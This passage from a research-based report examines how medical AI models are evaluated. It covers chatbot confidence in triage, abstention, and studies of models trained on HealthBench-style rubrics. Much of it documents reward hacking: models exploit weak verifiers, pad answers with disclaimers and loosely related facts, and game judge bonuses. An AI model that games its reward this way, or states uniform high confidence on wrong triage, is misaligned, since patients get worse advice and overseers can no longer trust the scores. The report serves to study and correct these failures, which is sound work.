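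Of the 1,665 confidence ratings, 95.6% (about 1,592) were "high", including those for all 23 missed emergencies. Only 888 triage decisions were correct, so at most 56% of the high-confidence decisions were correct. A clinician who reviewed only the lower-confidence decisions would have found none of the missed emergencies.

The problem with the chatbots' confidence rating is that it hardly ever changes. The "high" ratings on all 23 missed emergencies therefore don't show that the chatbots were especially confident when they missed one. If the ratings had nothing to do with accuracy, all 23 would still be "high" about 36% of the time ($0.956^{23}$).

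The 56% also depends on which level counts as correct. Fifty clinicians rated the cases, and pairs rating the same case chose the same level only 63% of the time. The chatbots' accuracy ranged from 62% to 87% when measured against the clinicians' consensus, with either of two neighbouring levels accepted in borderline cases. "High" might fairly describe the best of these results, but the word doesn't stand for a particular probability, so an ECE cannot be calculated from the study.

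The chatbots ranked the cases by urgency fairly well. When the researchers used each chatbot's earlier answers to adjust its cut-offs between urgency levels, average accuracy on newly worded messages about the same cases rose from 51.4% to 68.2%, and the chatbots recognised no fewer emergencies. The chatbots evidently had useful information about urgency that neither their chosen levels nor their confidence ratings conveyed.

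### Declining to answer

A model can also act on its uncertainty by not answering. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models that a right answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn nothing and a wrong answer would lose $\lambda$ points. Answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 99% for a penalty of 100. The models almost never declined to answer on MedQA or on tests of mathematics and science, however large the penalty.

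Training with these points as the reward worked much better than stating them in the prompt. On mathematics problems, a penalty of 10 cut a small Qwen model's rate of wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but the model declined to answer 34% of the questions. The researchers report the same trade-off on medical exam questions. On logic puzzles, a penalty of 20 made the model decline every question.

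Current models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual knowledge in six fields, including health. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of a model's responses, excluding correct ones, that were wrong answers rather than partial answers or abstentions. The rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 (measured in late October) and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra (measured in November). These are general figures, and the rates for medical questions could differ.

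A model that guesses often may still answer many questions correctly. The test also gives a net score, roughly the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54. Together with their guessing rates, these scores imply that Opus got about 65% of all questions right and 17% wrong, while Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Argon rarely guesses, but its net score was not among the top three, so it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly.

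## Open models trained on HealthBench and tested on HealthBench

Published experiments show that training open models on rubrics like HealthBench's can raise their HealthBench scores. In one experiment, an open model overtook o3 and GPT-5 on HealthBench Hard after training on the rest of the benchmark and grading its own answers.

### How Qwen3-32B passed o3

Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, kept the 1,000 Hard conversations for testing and trained on the other 4,000. They work at the Chinese company Ant Group and started from Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. For each training conversation, the model wrote four answers and graded them itself against the physicians' criteria. In a comparison run, a fixed copy of the original model did the grading. GPT-4.1 graded the final test:

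| Model | HealthBench Hard |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.147 |
| o3 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-32B, graded in training by a fixed copy | 0.446 |
| GPT-5 | 0.462 |
| Qwen3-32B, graded in training by itself (two runs) | 0.486 and 0.500 |

The same model gained 30 to 35 points from rubric-based training alone. That is more than GPT-5's unexplained 14.6-point lead over o3, so this kind of training could produce such a lead, though this doesn't show that OpenAI used it.

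Seeing good answers to HealthBench questions was not enough. When the researchers trained the model to imitate the benchmark's "ideal" answers, its Hard score fell from 0.199 to almost zero. (For this comparison, another model, Kimi K2, did the grading, and Qwen3-32B answered without reasoning first.)

The model's output grew during the rubric-based training until it reached the 6,144-token limit. Its scores for completeness and context awareness rose considerably, but its score for communication quality fell. In one example that shows both effects, a French-speaking user with no doctor nearby asks whether tetanus boosters are due every five years or every ten. The rubric gives 8 points for clarifying where the user lives and deducts 6 for stating the five-year rule for injuries without naming the country where it applies.

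The original model correctly recommended a routine booster every ten years but scored −6 out of a possible 8 points. The trained model scored all 8. It cited French rules and usefully invited the user to name their country, but its answer had 15 numbered sections and four separate summaries. The rubric did not penalise this unhelpful repetition.

### Contamination, rubric style and medical skill

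One HealthBench criterion, quoted by Agnoli and colleagues, deducts 8 points for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. A model could learn to avoid this penalty in three ways. It may have trained on this conversation and its rubric, in which case the test is contaminated. It may have learned the rubric style, in which caution earns points, and so may tell everyone who misses a dose of any drug to ask a pharmacist. Or it may have gained medical skill by learning why doubling warfarin is dangerous, in which case it can also advise a patient whose situation no rubric covers.

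Testing on new conversations can rule out contamination, but it can't distinguish medical skill from a style that earns rubric points, because the same style will earn points on similar rubrics. Telling them apart requires a different kind of test, such as an exam or a review by clinicians who don't use the rubric.

Ye and colleagues split the conversations so that the model did not train on any used for testing. The model probably still saw some of the test's criteria word for word during training, since about 15% of the criteria that Agnoli and colleagues used apply to more than one conversation. Training on 4,000 synthetic conversations similar to the originals also raised the score, though by less, so the gain does not depend entirely on HealthBench's own material. Ye and colleagues tested only on HealthBench, which they acknowledge as their main limitation, so it is impossible to tell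 from their results how much of the gain was medical skill.

### When the training grader also marks the test

The choice of grader can nearly double a score. Before any training, Qwen3-32B scored 0.147 on HealthBench Hard when graded by GPT-4.1, 0.250 when graded by Kimi K2 and 0.288 when it graded itself. Ye and colleagues switched to GPT-4.1 for the final test, which makes it unlikely that their model had merely learned to exploit its own grading errors.

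In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026), Lan, Xiong and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, randomly split HealthBench into 4,000 conversations for training and 1,000 for testing. In their main experiments, Qwen3-32B graded the responses in both sets. Their method rewards one of HealthBench's five axes at a time instead of combining all the criteria. The small model Qwen3-4B scored 0.716 with this method and 0.690 with ordinary rubric-based training. This is a fair comparison of the two methods, but the 0.716 can't be compared with o3's 0.60, because GPT-4.1 graded o3.

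Lan and colleagues also tried other graders in training and had Qwen3-32B check the results. These are Qwen3-4B's scores after ordinary rubric-based training:

| Grader in training | Score from that grader | Score from Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Weak graders are often lenient, which explains part of the gap, but the model may also have learned what its own grader wrongly accepts. The gap disappears in the last row only because the same model served as both graders. The random split kept the test conversations out of training, but it didn't stop the model from exploiting the grader. The study also had no test outside HealthBench, so its results can't distinguish medical skill from the style the rubrics reward.

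### Putting the criteria in the prompt

Health-SCORE, which Yang and colleagues at Optum AI first published in January 2026, replaces HealthBench's case-specific criteria with 29 general ones. The researchers derived them from the rubrics for health data tasks, such as writing clinical notes. One criterion forbids inventing clinical information. A language model selects the relevant criteria for each prompt, and a language-model judge uses them to reward answers in training. In testing, GPT-4.1 graded answers against the original case-specific criteria.

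Yang and colleagues held out some of the health data conversations for testing, but their 29 general criteria seem to draw on the rubrics for those conversations too. They checked 500 of the criteria they had sorted into groups, or 10%, so they sorted about 5,000. That is about as many as all 477 health data conversations have together, at about 10.5 each. The general criteria are, however, too broad to reveal specific answers.

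On the held-out conversations, Qwen3-8B scored 0.345 with Health-SCORE, 0.321 with criteria that a language model wrote for each prompt, and 0.278 with a single generic instruction. Health-SCORE also did best on CSEDB, a Chinese benchmark with different questions and its own rubrics for safety and effectiveness, so the models probably learned more than HealthBench's particular style. But CSEDB also uses rubrics and GPT-4.1 as the grader, so a style that suits rubric grading in general could raise scores there too.

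Longer answers do not explain these gains, since final answers averaged 364 tokens after training with Health-SCORE, compared with 683 for the original model. Yang and colleagues warn that a model could still exploit the rubrics with stock phrases or excessive disclaimers. One of their criteria rewards an answer simply for suggesting a healthcare provider.

Without any training, Yang and colleagues put the selected criteria into GPT-5's prompt. Its score for context awareness on health data tasks rose from 0.225 to 0.497, while its accuracy score rose only from 0.644 to 0.686. The results were almost the same with o3 as the grader. The prompt described what a good answer should do, but GPT-5's weights had not changed, so it had learned no medicine. When training produces a similar rise in context awareness, the model may likewise be using knowledge it already had.

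### HealthBench gains without exam gains

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *ConRub-Med*, kept HealthBench out of the training data altogether. They took 5,166 prompts from other collections, and their search for duplicates found none in HealthBench Hard. Three language models proposed criteria for each prompt, and the researchers kept only those that all three supported. Qwen3-32B graded answers in training, and GPT-4.1 graded the HealthBench test. The researchers also gave two models, with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters, five medical tests with fixed answers:

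| Test | 4B before | 4B after | 32B before | 32B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 6.3 | 39.0 | 9.5 | 33.2 |
| MedXpertQA | 16.6 | 17.0 | 22.4 | 17.6 |
| DiagnosisArena | 40.7 | 44.2 | 48.6 | 47.2 |
| MedMCQA | 57.5 | 59.1 | 69.0 | 68.6 |
| PubMedQA | 76.4 | 71.8 | 71.6 | 74.4 |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 78.4 | 79.5 | 85.2 | 86.1 |
| Average of the five fixed-answer tests | 53.9 | 54.3 | 59.4 | 58.8 |

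Both models improved greatly on HealthBench Hard, but their average scores on the other tests changed by less than a point. The 32B model lost almost 5 points on MedXpertQA, a difficult exam with about 2,400 questions. With that many questions, the drop is too large to be due to chance in which ones the exam includes, but it comes from a single training run.

This design rules out contamination from the added training data and shows that large HealthBench gains don't require HealthBench's own rubrics. The flat exam scores are the best evidence in these studies that the models learned little new medicine, but exams don't measure how well a model advises a patient, so the models' advice may still have improved. The training also affected more than rubric style. The 4B model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, rose from 42.0 to 59.4, perhaps because it had learned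 to work through problems at greater length. Its score for following precise instructions fell from 87.3 to 74.7.

The loss on exams is avoidable. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company NAVER, describes a model that combines specialists trained separately on exam-style questions and on consultations. Without extended reasoning, the model scored 41.87 on HealthBench Hard, up from 22.95 for the base model, and none of its four multiple-choice scores fell. But much of its HealthBench Hard score comes from longer answers, and correcting for length reduces it to 25.25.

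*HuatuoGPT-3* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also combined rubrics with exam questions, and the mixture beat rubrics alone on both kinds of test. Its 27-billion-parameter model beat GPT-6 Astra on HealthBench Hard (49.4 to 32.1) but scored lower on MedXpertQA (48.1 to 64.4). A hospital that looked only at HealthBench Hard would misjudge which model knows more medicine.

The grader used to train HuatuoGPT-3 was itself trained on GPT-4.1's verdicts. GPT-4.1 also graded HealthBench Hard, which may have raised the model's score there. On HealthBench Professional, HuatuoGPT-3 scored 71.4, compared with 33.3 for its base model. That test uses GPT-5.4 as the grader and corrects for length, so neither the link to GPT-4.1 nor answer length can fully explain the result.

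### Why the gains still matter

If a model meets more of the physicians' criteria on conversations it has never seen, its answers have improved by that standard. In Ye and colleagues' comparison, the trained model scored higher than the original on 82.5% of the test conversations.

Many criteria also describe behavior that patients need, whether or not it requires new knowledge. A model may have learned that doubling a dose of warfarin is dangerous, but this helps a patient only if the answer mentions it. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a user asks for a structured clinical note about a child's ear infection. The original Qwen3-32B added examination findings the user had not reported, such as a bulging eardrum, and scored −0.25. The version trained with Health-SCORE used only the facts provided and scored 0.82. Its note was more reliable even though the task required no new medical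 knowledge.

The way criteria are written can affect the size of these gains. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) used a language model to look for flaws in HealthBench Professional's criteria, and the model flagged 29.6% of them as bundling several points together. If a criterion requires two facts, an answer with only one gets no credit, but it would get half if each fact had its own criterion. Splitting such criteria and regrading the same answers changed scores by up to 15.9 points on the affected conversations, but the ranking of the models stayed the same.

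Having physicians compare answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which, would be a more direct test. In the ConRub-Med study, two medical experts rated the criteria rather than the model's answers, without knowing where the criteria came from. Each found 99.3% of the final criteria clinically relevant, compared with about 86% of those from a single language model. This supports the choice of criteria but does not show whether a model that meets more of them gives patients better advice.

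## Controlled experiments: what improves when a model is trained on medical rubrics

In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI compared a model's medical answers before and after rubric-based training, keeping everything else fixed. When they trained with a weak verifier, the model increasingly earned credit it did not deserve. A strong verifier greatly reduced that problem, but judges that did not see the rubric still preferred the model's answers from before the training.

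### One model, two verifiers

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a public collection in which language models wrote the criteria. One run used GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, and an otherwise identical run used OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. They also ran the same pair of experiments on science questions.

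Three frontier models from different developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), none of them used in training, regraded the answers with the same rubrics. On the untrained model's medical answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of these three models on 82.9% of criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B on 92.1%. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of all criteria, compared with 4.8% for GPT-OSS-120B.

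The weak verifier is a realistic choice because it is cheap. Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini, so some of the gain they measured may also have been credit that the model's answers didn't deserve.

### The exploitation rate

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues collected the criteria that the verifier now marked as met but had marked as not met at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these newly credited criteria, by weight, that all three judges reject:

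$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,N_k\,J_k}{\sum_k w_k\,N_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, $N_k$ is 1 if the criterion is newly credited, and $J_k$ is 1 if all three judges reject it. Suppose the verifier newly credits criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and all three judges reject only the one with a weight of 3. The exploitation rate is then 3/10, or 30%. A criterion that even one judge accepts does not count as exploited, so the rate probably understates exploitation.

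In the medical run with the weak verifier, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65%. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Using a larger model did not help. When the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 were trained with the weak verifier, their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

Part of that rise may come from how it is measured. A model's answers change from one check to the next, so the verifier will mistakenly credit some criteria it didn't credit before. Once real improvement slows, these chance mistakes make up a larger share of the new credits. But they can't explain why the weak verifier's overall score kept rising after the judges' score had levelled off. The judges' score for the medical run rose from 0.25 before training to 0.38 at step 250 and was 0.36 at step 450.

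HealthBench scores followed a similar pattern. On 1,000 of its conversations, graded by GPT-4.1, the untrained model scored 0.214. The weak-verifier run peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, while the strong-verifier run ended at 0.316. Mahmoud and colleagues report that the weak run lost a quarter of its gain, although the scores they list work out to 19%. The loss was modest, and both runs finished well above the untrained model, but a developer who watched only the weak verifier's score would have seen no reason to stop training.

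Regrading every checkpoint with three frontier models as judges is expensive, so the researchers also looked for a cheaper warning sign. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, collected its answers, and measured how likely the model was to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four runs, this likelihood peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the judges' score.

In the same check, the untrained model scored 0.75 according to the three judges when its prompt included the medical criteria. This was about twice the best score achieved by training with the weak verifier when the prompt did not include them. The model could already produce most of the content the rubrics required. Health-SCORE also raised GPT-5's score for context awareness by putting criteria in its prompt.

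### Three kinds of verifier error

GPT-5.4 described how the verifier had gone wrong in 53,447 cases from the four runs, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three main kinds. The published descriptions deliberately leave out the medical content. The table therefore pairs criteria adapted from the study's rubrics with invented answers that a verifier might wrongly credit:

| Error | Share of cases | Criterion | Answer |
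|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion as the whole | 36.0% | States that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, which dilutes the blood | Plasma volume rises in pregnancy. |
| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | Gives reasons to seek care for venous dermatitis, such as the risk of ulcers | See a doctor about the rash. |
| Matching the topic instead of the exact claim | 29.4% | Explains that venous dermatitis shares features with other skin conditions | A description of venous dermatitis that mentions no other condition |

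The weak verifier made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. About a third of the errors involved a criterion with several requirements, only some of which the answer met. Developers could remove this source of error by splitting such criteria, which are also common in HealthBench Professional.

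### Judging without the rubric

A verifier can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a poor answer if the rubric leaves out something important. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained model's answers to 500 medical prompts with those of the model trained with the strong verifier. When the three judges used the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%.

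The judges also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric, both on these prompts and on HealthBench:

| Quality | Medical prompts, before training | After | HealthBench, before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
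| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

On the medical prompts, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. All three judges rated the trained model's answers lower overall. The effect was much weaker on HealthBench. The judges chose a winner both with and without the rubric in 718 conversations. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model in 57% of these.

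However, the judges' instructions favoured the untrained model. The judges had to count false claims and rate a long list with several errors below a shorter answer that was fully accurate. An answer with five or more false claims got the lowest rating for factual correctness, however many true claims it contained. This is a defensible standard for medical advice, since a patient may act on any false claim. But judges with more neutral instructions might have preferred the untrained model less often.

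### Why the rubrics favoured longer answers

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal to an imbalance in the rubrics. Rubric writers can list facts that belong in an answer, but not every way it might mislead. When a language model sorted 12,956 criteria from the 500 rubrics, 90.2% of the weight rewarded including something and 8.6% penalised errors or unwanted content. On HealthBench, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%.

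After training, the model met more of every kind of inclusion criterion but little or no more of the others:

| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Clear style or formatting | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer, such as advice to see a doctor | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
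| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Avoiding something specific | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| No incorrect statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

Safety disclaimers increased the most, more than doubling, but the judges' safety rating fell slightly. A model can add "consult a healthcare provider" to any answer without working out whether the patient is in danger, so a higher score on criteria that reward disclaimers is weak evidence of safer advice.

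The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training, those that met more inclusion criteria contained more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20). But the share of claims that were incorrect barely correlated with meeting these criteria (−0.01). The model seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it said more. The hallucination rate per claim could therefore stay flat while the number of errors per answer rose.

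The researchers suggest that the effect was weaker on HealthBench because its rubrics are more balanced. That balance can't explain the ratings given without a rubric, because the model never trained on HealthBench's rubrics and the judges did not see them. More likely, the effect was weaker because the trained model wrote shorter answers to HealthBench's prompts, averaging 3,444 characters. Models trained on HealthBench, such as the one that outscored o3, may behave differently.

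### Limits of the Scale AI experiments

Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance between training runs. They also tested the larger models only with the weak verifier, so the preference for the untrained model under a strong verifier comes from a 7-billion-parameter model. A frontier model knows far more medicine, so more of what it adds to an answer should be true.

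The explanation based on rubric weights is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational because the researchers did not train a model on more balanced rubrics. The judges were all language models. Their verdicts on single criteria matched those of medical experts fairly well, but the study did not check whether experts agreed with them about which whole answer was better. Physicians might value completeness more than the judges did, or care more about one dangerous error.

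### Whether later studies found the same

Wang, Hao and colleagues showed in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026) that a known flaw in a judge can cause a model to game its reward. They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench with an ordinary rubric reward and, in some runs, added a bonus for an irrelevant feature. Without a bonus, the model's HealthBench score rose from 42.8 to 47.4. It reached only 44.4 with a bonus for certain words and 43.2 with one for blessing phrases, and it fell to 36.1 with one for self-praise.

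The model began to exploit the bonus for blessing phrases after about 68 steps, but took about 460 to exploit the one for self-praise. Wang and colleagues found that a model starts exploiting a flaw sooner when the feature it rewards already tends to appear in good answers. They also built an AI agent that reads training logs to find when the gaming starts. In each of the three HealthBench runs that showed gaming, the agent's best version placed the start within seven steps of when it occurred. The study supports the idea that verifier errors shape what a model learns. It does not test whether judges without a rubric prefer the untrained model, and it offers no remedy.

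*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) confirms the reversal with three training runs per setting. It measures "coverage" with the HealthBench criteria written for each conversation, and "appropriateness" with HealthBench's general Consensus criteria, such as whether a referral to emergency care is clear. Training Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical rubrics raised its coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The larger Qwen3-8B's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5.

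One Consensus conversation has a single message, "My baby has a fever." The trained 4B model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both criteria, one of which requires an emergency referral that is concise and direct enough to act on.

The size of the loss depends heavily on which model grades the answers. The 4B model's appropriateness score fell by 28 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the study's main judge, by 19 with GPT-5.6 Luna, and by 8 with a judge from the same family as the training verifier. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62 on OpenAI's check against physicians, below GPT-4.1's 0.71, and the study does not report how GPT-4.1 would have graded these answers. OpenAI based its error rates for GPT-5 on the same Consensus criteria, so if rubrics contributed to GPT-5's gains, OpenAI must have avoided this loss in appropriateness.

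When judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained 4B model in 66% of the medical comparisons with a clear winner, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 94%. However, both judges preferred the trained model for creative and other writing.

In October, *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reported the closest replication of Scale AI's experiment, using the same Qwen2.5-7B model, medical prompts and judging instructions but a different verifier. GPT-5.4 chose the model trained with ordinary rubric rewards over the untrained one on only 3.1% of medical prompts and 7.1% of HealthBench conversations. This is much worse than Scale AI's result, perhaps because the answers were longer, averaging 9,195 characters on the medical prompts. That length is probably close to the 2,000-token training limit. If the test used the same limit, it may have cut off many answers, which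 would also have made them less likely to be chosen.

### Attempts to repair the reward

Ryu and colleagues gave penalties more weight, but the trained model still won only 8.5% of comparisons on the medical prompts and 6.3% on HealthBench. Adding two general criteria, which required every part of an answer to be necessary and correct, raised the HealthBench figure to 18.5%, but the figure for the medical prompts was only 4.3%. Heavier penalties can't do much when a rubric names few of the possible errors, so these results don't rule out Scale AI's explanation, but they do rule out increasing the penalty weight alone as a fix.

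*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* blames the weighted sum, which lets a model offset a missed emergency with easier points elsewhere. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming one more rubric item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, and adding an unnecessary high-risk test did not lower it at all.

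The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. For example, a rubric for a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233, and the group for recognising an emergency has a weight of 59. Under a weighted sum, an answer that misses a 10-point criterion loses 10/233, or about 4%, of the reward. Under ProRubric, if that criterion is in the emergency group, the answer loses 59/233, or about 25%. ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short description that includes conditions for failing it, such as presenting the situation as non-urgent.

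These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Ordinary weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| More weight on critical criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Strong penalty for changing the original model | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| Original criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall rating based on the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
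| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Weighted sum with an added criterion for appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| ProRubric with the same added criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Grouping the original criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, which is good evidence that the weighted sum contributes to the problem. Adding one criterion to the ordinary sum, that the response should answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the user, helped almost as much. The study sets this result aside because the criterion closely resembles what the test measures, but the result still supports Scale AI's view that the rubrics leave out something important. Combining the two changes worked better than either alone.

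Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but hardly improved appropriateness. A length correction like OpenAI's might therefore not reveal a loss of appropriateness. The strong penalty for changing the original model preserved appropriateness mainly by preventing the model from learning much.

None of the reinforcement learning methods brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level. Fine-tuning on example answers did better, reaching 66.3. Each example was the answer that the rubric scored highest out of six for the same prompt. The fine-tuned model scored about the same as ProRubric on HealthBench but lost 5.7 points on MedQA. Rubrics may be safer for choosing good examples than for supplying rewards. The choice of examples matters, though, since Ye and colleagues' model did very badly after imitating HealthBench's own "ideal" answers.

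Ryu and colleagues instead changed the reward so that every sentence counts. Their method, FORK, calculates precision $P$, the share of sentences that are both correct and needed to meet the rubric. It then combines precision with the usual rubric score $C$:

$$R = \frac{2\,P\,C}{P+C}$$

Suppose one answer meets 36% of the rubric by weight, and 26% of its sentences are necessary and correct. A second answer meets 33%, and 53% of its sentences are necessary and correct. An ordinary rubric reward scores the first answer higher, but FORK scores the first 0.30 and the second 0.41. Under FORK, a model can no longer gain much by adding a long list of loosely related facts.

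With FORK, the trained model beat the untrained one in 68.0% of comparisons on the medical prompts and 74.1% on HealthBench. It still met 32.5% of the medical rubrics, compared with 22.6% for the untrained model, and its answers averaged 3,533 characters. This is the strongest result among these remedies, but the judge's instructions favoured short, accurate answers, as FORK's reward does, so the test overlaps considerably with the training. The grader also seems to rely on its own knowledge to judge whether a sentence is correct, whereas Baichuan's fact penalty uses a verifier that searches medical sources.

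In ConRub-Med, Zhu and colleagues used a simpler rule that deducts credit when an answer addresses a criterion incorrectly. The average score on their medical tests was 51.5 with this rule and 49.3 with ordinary yes-or-no grading. The training reward was lower with the new rule, so again a higher reward did not mean a better model.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study partly from Scale AI, tested randomly ignoring some of the criteria at each training step, so that meeting any one criterion would not always earn credit. Without this change, Qwen3-8B's score on HealthBench Hard, graded by Claude Sonnet 4.6, peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while its score from the training verifier, GPT-4o-mini, climbed to 72%. Ignoring about half the criteria raised the average Claude-graded score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1%. The peak barely changed, at 31.5%,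 so stopping ordinary training at the right moment would have worked about as well.
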